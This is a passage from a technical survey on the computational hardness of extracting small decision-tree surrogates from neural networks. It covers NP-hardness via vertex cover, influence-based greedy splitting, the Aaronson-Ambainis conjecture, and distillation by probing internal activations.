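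Conversely, a cover of k vertices gives a tree with at most k + m + mn questions. The tree asks about the vertices in the cover, looks for the other end of an edge, and then confirms that all the remaining vertices are 0. That last check leaves the two bounds too far apart to distinguish graphs by the size of their smallest covers. Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices and 1,500 edges, and its smallest cover has either 550 vertices or 600. The tree has at most about 1.5 million questions in the first case and at least 2,100 in the second, so we may not be able to tell from its size which case holds.

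The remedy is to add ℓ duplicate bits for every vertex. The amplified function outputs 1 only if the original bits mark an edge and all duplicates of its two ends are 1. The final check concerns only the original bits, so it doesn't grow, while the rest of the tree grows by a factor of ℓ + 1:

- With a cover of k vertices, some tree has at most (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn questions.
- If every cover has at least k′ vertices, every tree has at least (ℓ + 1)(k′ + m) questions.

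With 100,000 duplicates of each vertex, the smallest tree for our graph has at most 206.5 million questions if 550 vertices are enough to cover every edge, and at least 210 million if 600 are needed. We could use an algorithm that always found the smallest tree to determine which is true. We could run it without knowing the smallest cover, because answering its queries requires only the list of edges. For some fixed δ > 0, it is NP-hard to determine whether a graph's smallest cover has k vertices or (1 + δ)k, even when every vertex has only a few edges.

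### A small set of inputs that forces a large tree

These bounds apply to exact copies, but a surrogate only has to agree with the network on most of the inputs that occur. Koch and colleagues therefore looked for a small set of inputs on which every accurate tree must be large. Their set contains the input 00…0, the input for each edge, and every input made by changing a single 1 in an edge's input to 0.

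For the graph with edges AB and BC, the set is 000, 110, 011, 100, 010 and 001. The rule "B and at least one of A and C" is right on all six inputs and takes three questions, which is k′ + m. For the triangle, the set has seven inputs. The majority of the three bits is right on all seven and takes five questions, which is again k′ + m. The lower bound thus needs only these inputs. In the amplified version, the set has m(2ℓ + 3) + 1 inputs. For the graph with 1,000 vertices, that is about 300 million of the 2^(100 million) possible inputs.

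If all the inputs in the set are equally likely, any tree whose error is less than one divided by the size of the set must be right on all of them. This argument again covers only tiny errors, and it can't be extended to larger ones under these weights, because a tree that always outputs 0 is nearly perfect. Koch and colleagues therefore gave half of the probability to 00…0, a quarter to the edges' inputs and a quarter to the inputs with a bit turned off.

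Under the new weights, a tree with error at most α/16 must output 1 for at least a fraction 1 − α of the m edges, and the vertices on its all-no path must cover those edges. Finding such a partial cover is still hard. Adding both ends of every missed edge completes the cover with at most 2αm extra vertices. When every vertex has only a few edges, the smallest cover is proportional to m, so this increase is relatively small when α is small. The problem therefore stays NP-hard at a fixed error, later given as 1%, however many features there are.

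The task is still NP-hard if the algorithm receives complete descriptions of the function and the distribution, even if the function is given as a decision tree built from the trivial cover that includes every vertex. The algorithm then only has to shrink that tree, and this is NP-hard even if the smaller tree has to agree with the original only on the small set of inputs. If SAT takes exponential time, finding the smallest tree takes time 2^(n^c) for some c > 0.

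A network may also match a small tree only on the inputs that occur. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* covers this case and allows the output tree to be any size. In the medical example, the rule "ill if any test at all is positive" is right for every patient, and we can write it down without knowing the best panel. After the parity substitution, this rule becomes a small circuit. Under ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a tree with error 1/n, even when given the full circuit and a program that generates patients. The bound is only slightly above polynomial because the exponent grows roughly as log log n. For 1,000 features, that is about 3.3 in base 2.

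### Accepting a somewhat larger tree

A person who wants a readable copy would usually accept a tree twice the minimum size. The 2023 proof doesn't rule out finding one, since the two cases in our example differ by only 1.7%. A simple algorithm also always finds a vertex cover at most twice the minimum size, so the reduction can't directly prove hardness for large approximation factors.

In their 2024 paper on approximation, Koch and colleagues took the parity of r independent copies of the function. Putting a copy of one tree under every leaf of another multiplies their sizes. The lower bound multiplies in the same way, so a ratio of 1 + δ between the two cases becomes (1 + δ)^r. In our example, 42 copies raise the ratio from 1.017 to slightly more than 2.

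Multiplying the lower bound is the difficult part, because a tree with some errors might be much smaller than an exact one. The proof repairs such a tree by adding questions where it goes wrong. It also constructs a distribution under which any tree that needs many repairs has a large error. An accurate tree therefore needs few repairs. It cannot be much smaller than the smallest exact tree, because repairing it would then produce an exact tree smaller than the smallest one.

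For any constant C, finding a decision tree within a factor of C of the minimum size is NP-hard, even when the learner can query the function. If SAT has no randomised quasipolynomial-time algorithm, the task remains hard for factors as large as 2^((log s)^γ), for any γ < 1.

However, the permitted error shrinks quickly as C grows. The lower bound for r copies is

[(ℓ + 1)(k′ + m)]^r − ε[8m(ℓ + 1)]^r.

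Since k′ is at most m, this is positive only if ε is below 4^(−r). For the 42 copies in our example, ε must be below about 5 × 10^(−26). The error is constant in that it doesn't depend on the number of features, but in this example the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds a 99% faithful tree of twice the minimum size.

A query algorithm might still beat the 1989 algorithm if it can return a tree of any size. Koch and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no such algorithm can succeed in time n^o(log s), even when the target is exactly a small tree. Koch's December 2025 thesis still lists this as a conjecture.

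### Worst-case inputs and readable trees

The main objection to all these lower bounds is that they hold only for specially constructed distributions, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. In the vertex cover proof, all the probability falls on a small set of inputs, and every input in it except 00…0 is one bit away from another with the opposite label. A network's real inputs may be distributed very differently. Under the uniform distribution, a query algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan finds an accurate small tree in almost polynomial time. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a slower algorithm that also tests whether the data look uniform enough for its guarantee to hold.

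The popular program XGBoost boosts many small, weak trees into an accurate predictor. The decoding result shows that finding even one such tree can be intractable, so the data on which XGBoost succeeds must be easier than the worst case. Koch's thesis draws a different lesson from the success of CART and C4.5, that these algorithms may never have efficient counterparts with strong guarantees.

The hard cases also involve trees that are too large to read. In the vertex cover example, the smallest tree has over 200 million questions, and in every row of the table the target grows with the number of features, n. If the target stays at 64 leaves while n grows, the 1989 algorithm runs in polynomial time, though with an exponent of about 12. One theorem in the thesis comes closer to readable trees, because it concerns trees far smaller than the number of features. Assuming ETH, and with an error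 of 1/n, an algorithm that must return a tree no larger than the target needs time n^(c log s), so the exponent grows with the logarithm of the tree's size, s.

If a program extracts a tree with 5,000 leaves from a network, there may be no smaller tree that closely matches the network, or the program may have missed one. Proving that no such tree exists can also be intractable, since the 2023 reduction rules out efficient algorithms even for only testing whether a function is close to a small tree.

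## Whether ordinary input distributions make the search feasible

Every known hardness proof for tree learning uses a specially constructed input distribution, so finding a small tree may be much easier on the inputs a network actually receives. Most encouraging results assume the uniform distribution, though a few newer ones allow features that are biased but independent. Very few results cover correlated features, which are the norm in real data.

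### Splitting on the most influential feature

A feature's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the network's output on a random input. In *Top-down induction of decision trees*, Guy Blanc, Jane Lange and Li-Yang Tan studied a greedy program that chooses its questions by influence, which it estimates by running the network on pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. The program starts with a single leaf. At each step, it:

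1. finds the most influential feature at every leaf, considering only the inputs that reach that leaf;
2. scores the leaf by multiplying that influence by the probability of reaching the leaf;
3. replaces the leaf that has the highest score with a question about its most influential feature;
4. stops if the tree, with the best label at each leaf, has error at most ε.

This works on the earlier example, where the label is 1 exactly when two particular features differ. Neither feature alone is correlated with the label, so C4.5 and CART can miss them. But flipping either one always changes the label, so both have influence 1, and all other features have influence 0. The program splits on those two features and stops at four leaves, which is optimal.

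The day-and-night lock is a milder case. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the lock opens for half of the daytime inputs and half of the nighttime inputs, so splitting on the time of day doesn't improve CART's score. CART splits on the badge or the code first and then needs six leaves for an exact copy, although four are enough for the best tree. All three features have an influence of 1/2, so the influence program may start with any of them.

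### Why a small tree has an influential feature

The program's guarantee rests on an inequality that O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio proved in 2005. If a tree asks Δ questions on average and outputs 1 with probability p, some feature has influence at least

4p(1 − p)/Δ.

For the lock, p is 1/2 and Δ is 2, so some feature must have influence at least 1/2. All three features have influence exactly 1/2.

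We can prove the inequality by comparing two independent random inputs, x and y. We first copy the values of the features that the tree reads on x from x onto y, so the tree gives the altered y the same output as x. We then undo the copies one at a time, in the order in which the tree read the features. Each step redraws one feature of an otherwise random input, so it changes the output with probability at most half the largest influence. Returning to the original y takes Δ steps on average. The outputs on x and y differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so 2p(1 − p) is at most Δ times half the largest influence.

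Under the uniform distribution, a tree with s leaves tests at most log s features on average (logarithms are base 2). Therefore, as long as the program's tree has error above ε, some leaf must have a fairly influential feature. To measure progress, Blanc, Lange and Tan add up the influences of all features at each leaf and average these totals over the leaves. This average starts at log s or below, is never less than the tree's error, and falls with each split by exactly the score of the leaf being split.

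When the tree has j leaves, at least one of them accounts for a share ε/j of the error, so the best score is at least ε/(j log s). These guaranteed reductions shrink as the tree grows. Their sum grows only as the logarithm of the number of leaves, which is why the bound on the tree's size is so large. A finer estimate for the early steps gives

s^O(log(s/ε)·log(1/ε))

leaves, if the network agrees everywhere with some tree of s leaves.

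The bound is of little use for trees small enough to read. A tree with s leaves tests at most s − 1 features, and the program never tests a feature with no influence, so even without the bound, the tree it builds has at most 2^(s−1) leaves. Even if the hidden constant is one, the bound at 1% error is lower than 2^(s−1) only when s is above about 1,100.

### Where greedy splitting fails

The most influential feature can be the wrong one to query first. *Top-down induction of decision trees* shows this with a layered function. Each layer has two switches and a value bit, except the last, which is a single bit. If at least one switch in a layer is on, the function outputs that layer's value bit. Otherwise, it moves to the next layer.

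A tree that tests the switches first needs 4h + 2 leaves for h layers. But the value bit has influence 3/4 and each switch has influence 1/4, so the program tests the value bit first. It then has to test the switches and build the rest of the tree separately for each value of that bit. This doubling at every layer produces 6·2^h − 4 leaves. With 20 layers, 82 leaves are enough, but the program builds about 6.3 million.

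This exponential failure depends on requiring exact agreement. Only one input in 64 gets past the third layer, so the program's tree can stop there with 36 leaves and still be more than 99% faithful.

A more elaborate construction makes the program fail at any fixed error below 1/2. It replaces each value bit with the parity of many bits and arranges the switches so that most inputs reach the last layer. Each parity bit then matters on only a small share of inputs, but the bits in the last layer matter on even fewer, so the program reads all the parity bits first and builds a separate copy of the remaining layers for every combination of their values. For some targets, its tree must grow to size s^Ω(log s), up to lower-order factors in the exponent, which nearly matches the upper bound.

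These results concern influence, which ID3, C4.5 and CART don't measure. But for monotone functions, a feature's influence equals its correlation with the output. Under the uniform distribution, all three programs then choose the most influential feature at a leaf, although they may split the leaves in a different order. Blanc, Lange and Tan constructed monotone functions that a tree with s leaves can compute, but for which every program of this type builds a tree with at least about s^((log s)^(1/4)) leaves, again up to lower-order factors. They consider this better evidence of the programs' limits than the parity example, because real data are unlikely to resemble parity. The exponent grows slowly, however, and is only about 2.1 for a target with a million leaves.

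When queries aren't available, a program can look for correlations between the output and small groups of features, as Blanc and colleagues proposed in their 2020 paper on a higher-order splitting criterion. They score a feature by adding up the squared correlations between the output and the parity of each small group that contains it, with less weight on larger groups. On the two-feature parity, the pair's parity is perfectly correlated with the label, so both features score highly. But for a 64-leaf target at 1% error, the guarantee requires groups of several hundred features or more, and the running time grows exponentially with group size.

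### Trying more than one question

In the layered example, the switches are good features to split on first, and their influence of 1/4 is still substantial. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*. At each node, their algorithm tries every feature with enough influence and keeps the one that leads to the best tree.

The search can safely ignore features with little influence. Suppose a good tree tests a feature whose influence at that node is below some threshold τ. Replacing the test with whichever of its two subtrees fits better changes few outputs. Repeating this throughout a tree with s leaves adds at most τ log s to the error, and every remaining test uses a feature with influence at least τ. The influences of all features add up to at most log s, so at most (log s)/τ features qualify at any node.

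With 64 leaves and an added error of 1%, τ is 1/600 and the limit is 3,600 candidates. This limit has no effect on a network with 1,000 features, but it removes nearly all the features of a network with a million. The table compares running times and tree sizes at a fixed error. It includes a 2002 algorithm by Mehta and Raghavan that uses dynamic programming to find the best small tree from random examples.

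| Algorithm | Inputs | Access | Running time | Leaves in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989 | Any distribution | Examples | n^O(log s) | n^O(log s) |
| Mehta and Raghavan, 2002 | Uniform | Examples | n^O(log s) | s |
| Greedy splitting on influence | Uniform | Queries | poly(n)·s^O(log s) | s^O(log s) |
| Search among influential features | Uniform | Queries | poly(n)·s^O(log log s) | s |

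When s is polynomial in n, the last algorithm takes n^O(log log n) time, which is why Blanc and colleagues call it almost polynomial. Koch and colleagues proved that for worst-case distributions, even finding a tree within a constant factor of the smallest size is NP-hard with queries.

The search also works when the network only approximately matches a small tree, which is the realistic case for a surrogate. If the best tree with s leaves has error opt, the algorithm returns a tree with s leaves and error at most opt + ε. This takes an extra step because even a small mismatch can make every feature look important. Suppose a network matches a small tree on 90% of inputs and outputs the parity of all its features on the rest. Every feature then has an influence of roughly 10% or more. The algorithm therefore averages the network's output over slightly altered copies of each input, so the parity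 averages out to about 1/2 and most features lose their influence.

### Biased and correlated features

*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* keeps the features independent, as they are under the uniform distribution, but allows each its own probability of being 1. Influence then means the probability that redrawing a feature from its own distribution changes the output. If the best exact tree has maximum depth D and average depth Δ, greedy splitting reaches error ε with at most

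max[(eΔ/(εD))^(ΔD), e^(ΔD)]

leaves. For balanced trees, this slightly improves on the earlier bound for the uniform distribution. The separate role of average depth also helps with lopsided trees, in which a few paths are long but most inputs stop early.

The bound is still very loose for small trees. The lock has D = Δ = 2 when all inputs are equally likely, so at 1% error the theorem's bound is 5.5 billion leaves, although a tree on three bits never needs more than eight. The analysis also doesn't cover CART's pruning or its thresholds on continuous features.

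The paper argues that some quasipolynomial growth is unavoidable, and it cites a 2023 lower bound by Koch, Strassle and Tan as a result for the uniform distribution. That bound, from *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing*, is actually for a distribution constructed from a set cover problem. Under the uniform distribution, the almost-polynomial search returns a tree no larger than the target. Greedy splitting does need superpolynomial trees for some targets under that distribution, but the evidence for this is the layered construction, not the 2023 bound.

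Independence is a strong assumption. Patients' ages, diagnoses and prescriptions are related, so flipping one feature can produce a record that would never occur. Influence then partly measures how the network behaves on impossible inputs. For example, if every visitor to the lock has either a badge or a code but not both, flipping the badge bit always produces a visitor with both or neither.

*Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (2023) allows some correlation between features. It considers distributions that a shallow tree can divide into regions where the remaining features are uniform. Its algorithm learns this tree and then runs a uniform-distribution learner in each region. The badge-or-code visitors have such a distribution, since a tree that splits on the badge and the code separates the possible combinations from the impossible ones. High-dimensional data with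 many weak correlations may not have such a shallow tree.

### Low-degree polynomials

The 2005 inequality applies to functions that already have a small tree. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured a similar result for polynomials, which could show that a shallow tree exists in the first place. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of features it multiplies together in any term. We can write the lock as

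day × badge + (1 − day) × code,

which has degree two. Any tree of depth d gives a polynomial of degree at most d in this way, but a polynomial of low degree can also take values between 0 and 1, as a network's score does.

Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved the conjecture in November 2026. If a polynomial of degree at most d takes values between 0 and 1 on all bit strings, and its variance under the uniform distribution is at least ε, then some variable has influence at least

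(ε/d)^7.

For functions with values between −1 and 1, the paper gives the sharper bound c·Var^(5/2)/d^6, where c is a constant. Influence here is based on the average squared change in the output. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that Turturean found the proof using a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence with a non-public Anthropic model. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) proves the result differently, using a corollary of the 2005 inequality.

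The theorem would fail without the limit on the polynomial's values. If n features each take the value +1 or −1, their sum divided by √n is a polynomial with degree one and variance one, but each feature's influence is only of order 1/n. The theorem doesn't apply to this polynomial because its value can be as large as √n.

Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to prove limits on the advantage of quantum computers. They showed that, if the conjecture holds, an ordinary algorithm can approximate a quantum algorithm's acceptance probability on most inputs with only polynomially more queries. An ordinary algorithm that chooses each query based on earlier answers is a decision tree, so their argument also applies to surrogates.

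Repeating the greedy argument gives a depth for the tree. At every leaf where the polynomial's variance is still at least ε, the tree queries the most influential variable. These queries lower the total influence, which starts at d or less and can't fall below zero. So after about d^8/(δε^7) levels, at most a fraction δ of inputs are at leaves where the variance is still ε or more. At the other leaves, the polynomial's average value is a good approximation for most inputs.

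This depth doesn't depend on the number of features, so a network with a million inputs has the same guarantee as one with a hundred. But the bound is too large to guarantee a readable tree. For degree two, with ε and δ both at 1%, the formula allows 2.6 × 10^18 levels. The theorem also doesn't help with majority votes over very many bits, because shallow trees can't approximate them and therefore no bounded polynomial of fixed degree can either.

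A proof of the conjecture for uniform inputs also covers some other distributions. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) showed that versions of the conjecture are equivalent for several families of distributions, including independent features whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and inputs chosen uniformly from those with a fixed number of ones.

### Counting queries instead of time

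Another way to avoid assumptions about the distribution is to fix a finite pool of inputs and count how many of them an algorithm must label before it can deduce all the other labels. Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, did this for real-valued features, with the pool chosen as unfavourably as possible. Each label corresponds to one box with sides parallel to the axes. For N inputs, n features and k boxes:

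- Boxes that may overlap require on the order of kn·log(N/kn) queries.
- Leaves of a decision tree require on the order of n + log N queries when k is constant, though the upper bound contains a factor of 2^O(k).
- Decision lists with k leaves need at most on the order of k²(n + log N) queries.

With 100 features, a million inputs and four boxes, the formula for overlapping boxes gives about 4,500 queries, ignoring constant factors, and the formula for lists gives about 1,900. The tree structure helps because one question separates whole groups of labels, so the algorithm doesn't have to locate every side of every box. For lists, the factor that depends on k is quadratic instead of exponential.

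These counts assume that each leaf has its own label, but a two-class network's output doesn't show which leaf an input would reach. Suppose a three-leaf tree outputs 1 only when a single feature lies between two thresholds, and only one input in a pool of a million falls in that range. Binary search would find that input in about 20 queries if the answers were "below", "inside" and "above". With only 0 and 1 as answers, every other input gives the same answer, so finding the exception takes half a million queries on average. Black and colleagues note that trees with two labels can require a number of queries proportional to the size of the pool.

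This difficulty comes from requiring the tree to label every input correctly. A tree that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one input in a million, so the example doesn't make it hard to find a surrogate with high average fidelity.

### What would settle the question

A proof that tree learning is hard under the uniform distribution would show that the difficulty is not limited to artificial input distributions. Koch and colleagues suggest starting from learning parities with noise, in which an algorithm must identify a parity function from random examples, some of them wrongly labeled. Cryptographers and learning theorists have studied this problem extensively and believe it is hard. The current reduction would need to be modified because it turns the problem's uniform examples into non-uniform ones.

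Even then, the result might not apply to surrogates. Noisy parities are hard to learn from random examples, but someone copying a network can query it. There is already strong evidence that learning from uniform examples alone is hard. Algorithms that use only statistical averages need n^Ω(log s) time, and a polynomial-time algorithm of any kind would solve a long-standing problem about finding the few features that matter.

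The more relevant open question is therefore whether a polynomial-time algorithm with queries exists for the uniform distribution. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) posed it formally in *Open Problem*, and it was open even for algorithms that may return a larger tree than necessary. One of their ideas is to try many influential features near the root and only a constant number further down. This would run in polynomial time, but nobody had shown that it always finds an accurate tree. They suggest starting with monotone functions, an easier case, or allowing the output to be a branching program or a tree with linear questions.

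Neither answer would settle what happens on correlated data. To settle that, theorists would need a hardness proof for a distribution that resembles real inputs, or an algorithm whose guarantee depends on a property users can check in their own data. Experiments could also help by running a wider search than CART's on trained networks and their usual inputs. If that search regularly found much smaller trees at the same fidelity, it would show that greedy programs miss good surrogates in practice. If it rarely did, the size of extracted trees would more likely reflect the networks themselves.

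## Whether reading the network's internals makes the search feasible

The algorithms discussed so far learn about a network only by running it. Someone building a surrogate often has the weights too, and can record what every internal unit computes on any input. Boix-Adserà proved that an algorithm with this access can find a small tree in polynomial time on uniform inputs if the internal units already hold the tree's intermediate steps in an easily readable form. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time with queries alone.

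### Distillation and learning

PAC-distillation has the same goal as PAC learning but gives the algorithm the network itself. Its definition uses a source class, such as networks, and a target class, such as trees with at most s leaves. A single algorithm must work for every model in the source class and every input distribution D.

When a network depends on only k of its d input bits, queries alone can recover the whole function. This takes on the order of k log d + 2^k log(1/δ) runs of the network, or roughly 5,000 for ten relevant bits out of 1,000. Trees are harder because finding the smallest one is NP-hard even with queries for worst-case distributions, which is why Boix-Adserà turned to the network's internals.

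### What the units must contain

Let φ(x) be the list of activations (outputs) of all the internal units on input x. A partial path of a tree is the set of answers that leads from the root to some node, leaf or not. The linear representation assumption is that every partial path S of the hidden tree has a weight vector w, with norm at most τ, such that for every bit string x, w·φ(x) is 1 if x gives all the answers in S and 0 otherwise.

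A network can compute a tree exactly and still fail this condition. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute the day-and-night lock. The first unit computes day + badge − 1 and the second computes code − day, with negative results replaced by zero. Each unit is 1 in one of the two cases in which the lock opens and 0 otherwise, so their sum is the correct output. But no weighted sum of the two units equals the day bit, because both units are 0 for a visitor with neither badge nor code, whether it is day or night. If the activations also include the day bit and a constant 1, all seven partial paths become readable. For instance, "day and no badge" is the day bit minus the first unit.

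The limit on the weights matters because a large network may be able to represent almost anything with enormous weights. Boix-Adserà cites theoretical work on networks trained by gradient descent to compute a function of k features. After training, weights whose size doesn't depend on d are enough to represent any function of those k features, whereas before training some of these functions need weights of length at least d^Ω(k).

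### Probing and assembling

The algorithm first searches for conjunctions that might be partial paths, then builds a tree from them:

1. Start with the empty conjunction, which every input satisfies.
2. For each conjunction on the current list, draw random bit strings and find the weighted sum of activations that best predicts which strings satisfy it. This fitted sum is a linear probe.
3. Discard the conjunctions whose probes have large errors.
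4. Extend each remaining conjunction by one feature or its negation, and repeat from step 2 up to a depth limit.
5. For each conjunction found, use inputs from D to estimate the probability that an input satisfies it and the network outputs 1, minus the probability that an input satisfies it and the network outputs 0.
6. Choose the tree whose leaves have the best total score.

The total adds the estimates at leaves labeled 1 and subtracts those at leaves labeled 0, which gives 2 × fidelity − 1. For the lock with uniform inputs, the tree that checks only the badge has a total of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so its fidelity is 75%. The exact tree has a total of 1. Dynamic programming finds the best total by computing the best subtree of each permitted size below each conjunction.

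The search keeps the right paths because every shorter part of a partial path is itself a partial path, which the probes should also accept. The search is fast only if few other conjunctions survive. We can see why by considering parities. Under the uniform distribution, an input satisfies a conjunction of k features with probability 2^(−k), and when it does, the parity of those features is fixed. If we write parity as +1 or −1, the average of the conjunction times the parity is ±2^(−k).

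Suppose a weighted sum of length at most τ equals the conjunction. The activations must then also correlate with the parity. Multiplying each activation by the parity and averaging gives a list of numbers whose length must be at least 2^(−k)/τ. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared lengths of these lists, added over all parities, can't exceed B², where B is the greatest length of φ(x). At most 4^k·τ²B² sets of k features can therefore pass. Each set has 2^k conjunctions, one for each choice of negations, which gives a limit of

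8^k · τ²B².

Boix-Adserà obtains the same bound, up to a constant, using determinants. If τB is 10, at most 3.3 million five-feature conjunctions survive. With 1,000 features, the next round needs at most 6.5 billion probes, compared with nearly 9 × 10^16 possible conjunctions of six features.

Real probes have some error, and the published lemma allows too much of it. Its limit on the mean squared error is 2^(−k−2), or 1/16 for two features. If features are coded as ±1, a weighted sum of two features and a constant matches their conjunction with exactly that error. So if a network's activations only copied 1,000 inputs, all two million two-feature conjunctions would meet the limit, which is ten times the number the lemma allows. The proof uses a tolerance of order 4^(−k), for which the lemma's bound on the number of conjunctions is correct. Using this stricter tolerance in the algorithm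 doesn't change the form of its running time.

For uniform inputs, that time is polynomial in the numbers of features, activations and leaves, and in 1/ε, τ and B. The search can stop at a depth of order log(s/ε), since very few random inputs go deeper. For other distributions, most inputs might follow a long path, so the search has to go to the tree's full depth r, and the time is also polynomial in 2^r. This is acceptable for a balanced tree, where 2^r is about s. But for a chain of 100 questions, which has only 101 leaves, 2^r is about 10^30.

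### Recovering planted trees

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on random trees over 100 input bits, with five trees at each depth from two to five, and trained a five-layer residual network (ResNet) for each tree on 100,000 uniformly random examples, or a million for the deepest trees. In each round, the search kept a set number of conjunctions with the lowest probe error on held-out inputs, rather than applying a fixed error threshold. The agreement figures compare the extracted tree with the planted one.

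| Depth | Conjunctions kept per round | Agreement across the five trees | Average number of probes | Share of all possible probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2,141 | 11% |
| 3 | 10 | 87–100% | 4,090 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 100% | 48,894 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 10 | 74–88% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 539,362 | 0.02% |

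With the widest search, four of the five depth-five trees reached 100% agreement, rounded to the nearest percentage point. The fifth reached 97%, as it would if it mislabeled one of 32 equally likely leaves. Scores of 94% and 87% recur at depth four, where mislabeling one of 16 leaves lowers agreement by about 6 points. The errors may therefore affect whole leaves instead of being scattered among the inputs.

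These results support the assumption for networks trained on small trees and uniform inputs. They don't show that reading the internals was necessary, because the comparison is with probing every possible conjunction, not with a search that only queries the network. A tree of depth five tests at most 31 of the 100 features, and queries alone can find those features.

### How many samples distillation needs

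Distillation can need very few samples if we ignore computing time. Suppose that for every error ε and failure probability δ, some algorithm can distill the source class into the same target class. Boix-Adserà calls this perfect distillation and proves that (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples, rounded up, are then enough for any countable set of inputs. For 1% error at 99% confidence, that is 461 samples, however complicated the two classes are. The earlier bound for learning a 16-leaf tree over 100 features was about 10,000 examples.

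In the earlier example of even numbers, the target class contains the rules "even and at most n" for every n. None of these rules equals evenness, but we can draw 461 numbers from the distribution and use the largest as n. The resulting rule is wrong only on even numbers above n, which are unlikely to make up more than 1% of the distribution.

For bit strings of fixed length, however, perfect distillation requires the network to exactly equal some tree in the target class. It then needs no samples, but few real networks will meet this condition. The realistic goal is agnostic distillation, which requires only a tree nearly as good as the best one available but can take a very large number of samples. Boix-Adserà divides a finite set of inputs into pairs and considers target functions that each make a mistake on one input from every pair. If one input in each pair is slightly rarer, the best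 function makes its mistakes on the rarer inputs, and finding it requires enough samples to tell which inputs are rarer. For 50-bit inputs, getting within 1% of the best error with 99% confidence takes at least 280 trillion samples.

Small trees don't cause this problem, because there are far fewer of them than functions in that example. By a standard bound, about two million samples are enough to come within 1% of the best 16-leaf tree over 100 features. But no quantity like the VC dimension can determine how many samples agnostic distillation needs in general. Boix-Adserà credits Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin with pointing out that this follows from an earlier result about a problem that the standard axioms of set theory can't settle.

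### Why the hardness proofs still stand

Koch and colleagues used their vertex cover construction to prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even when the algorithm receives a complete description of the target. A network's weights are also a complete description, but the polynomial running time doesn't contradict this result, because it depends on the activations containing the small tree's partial paths. The list of edges in the construction doesn't show those paths. One of them includes a question about every vertex in a small cover, so activations that contained it would in effect contain the solution to the hard problem. In the earlier example with 1,000 vertices, this path also has at least 550 questions, so a factor of 2^depth makes the guarantee useless.

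Depth doesn't explain the other main hardness result. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* proves that the search is hard even when the target depends on only log s features on the inputs that occur. A tree that matches the target on those inputs has depth log s, so 2^depth is only s. But the target may depend on many more features on other inputs. In the medical example, "ill if any test is positive" matches a small panel of tests only on actual patients. Boix-Adserà instead requires the network to match the tree, and the activations to contain its paths, on all bit strings, including ones that never occur in the data.

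A network trained on real records is likely to be closer to the medical example, because training gives it little reason to behave like a small tree on impossible patients. Boix-Adserà suggests that the guarantee could extend to an approximate assumption, in which the probes need only a small average error under a given distribution. The parity argument supports this for uniform inputs but fails for correlated inputs, because parities may no longer be uncorrelated. If 100 features always match one another in the data, all 75 million conjunctions of five of them are the same function there, and a probe fitted to the data must accept all of them or none. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but many weaker correlations could also let many conjunctions through.

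### Networks that repeat a simple rule

Some networks may compute a small decision tree repeatedly. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, studied algorithms in which each vertex of a graph holds one bit and updates it every round using a decision tree. Their surrogate is a graph neural network that applies such a tree in a loop, so a reader has to understand both the tree and the loop.

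They prove that the loop can't always be removed. Consider whether a path of at most two edges connects the first vertex of a graph to the last. We can compute this in two rounds. In the first, each of the other vertices sets its bit to 1 if it has edges to both the first and the last vertex. In the second, the last vertex sets its bit to 1 if it has a direct edge to the first vertex or if any other vertex's bit is 1. For 50 vertices, the trees for these rules have fewer than 200 leaves in total. (The more usual rule, which asks whether any neighbour is already connected, would itself need a huge tree.)

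A single tree that reads the edges and outputs the answer needs at least 1.5^(n−2) leaves for n vertices, or about 280 million for n = 50. Before it outputs no, it must check that the direct edge is absent and that each of the other 48 vertices lacks at least one of its two edges, so each leaf that outputs no covers very few graphs. The bound applies only to exact copies. If every edge is present with probability 1/2, a tree that always outputs yes is wrong on fewer than one graph in a million.

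Le and Weber adapt the probing method by testing whether the activations contain the result of running the whole loop with a single conjunction as its rule. The running time is polynomial in s^n and 2^(nrl), where l is the number of rounds and r is the depth of the rule, so they describe the method as efficient only when n and l are fixed and r is small. Even then, the bound can exceed the time needed to list every input. Their largest experiment has six vertices, six rounds and depth five, which makes 2^(nrl) equal to 2^180. A simple graph on six vertices with a starting bit for each takes 21 bits to describe, so a complete table has about two million rows.

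The experimental results were also much weaker than those for ordinary trees. The extracted surrogates were about 75% accurate at depth two, 90% at depth three, and between 63% and 69% at depths four and five. The networks were only 88% and 79% accurate at depths four and five, which explains part of the shortfall there. But at depth two, the surrogate reached only 76% even though the network was perfect and the widest search tried every conjunction. Keeping 200 conjunctions per round instead of ten changed the accuracy by less than five points at every depth. The bottleneck is probably how the conjunctions are selected and assembled. The experiment used shortcuts for these steps because the full method required too much computation even for six vertices.

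### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers have mostly tested linear representation in language models, often without stating the hypothesis precisely. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a testable version must specify the model, the location in it, the feature, the distribution of inputs and the permitted error. They also distinguish between features that a probe can read and features that the network uses. The tree-building algorithm only needs a probe to be able to read the features, because its assembly step checks candidate trees against the network's output.

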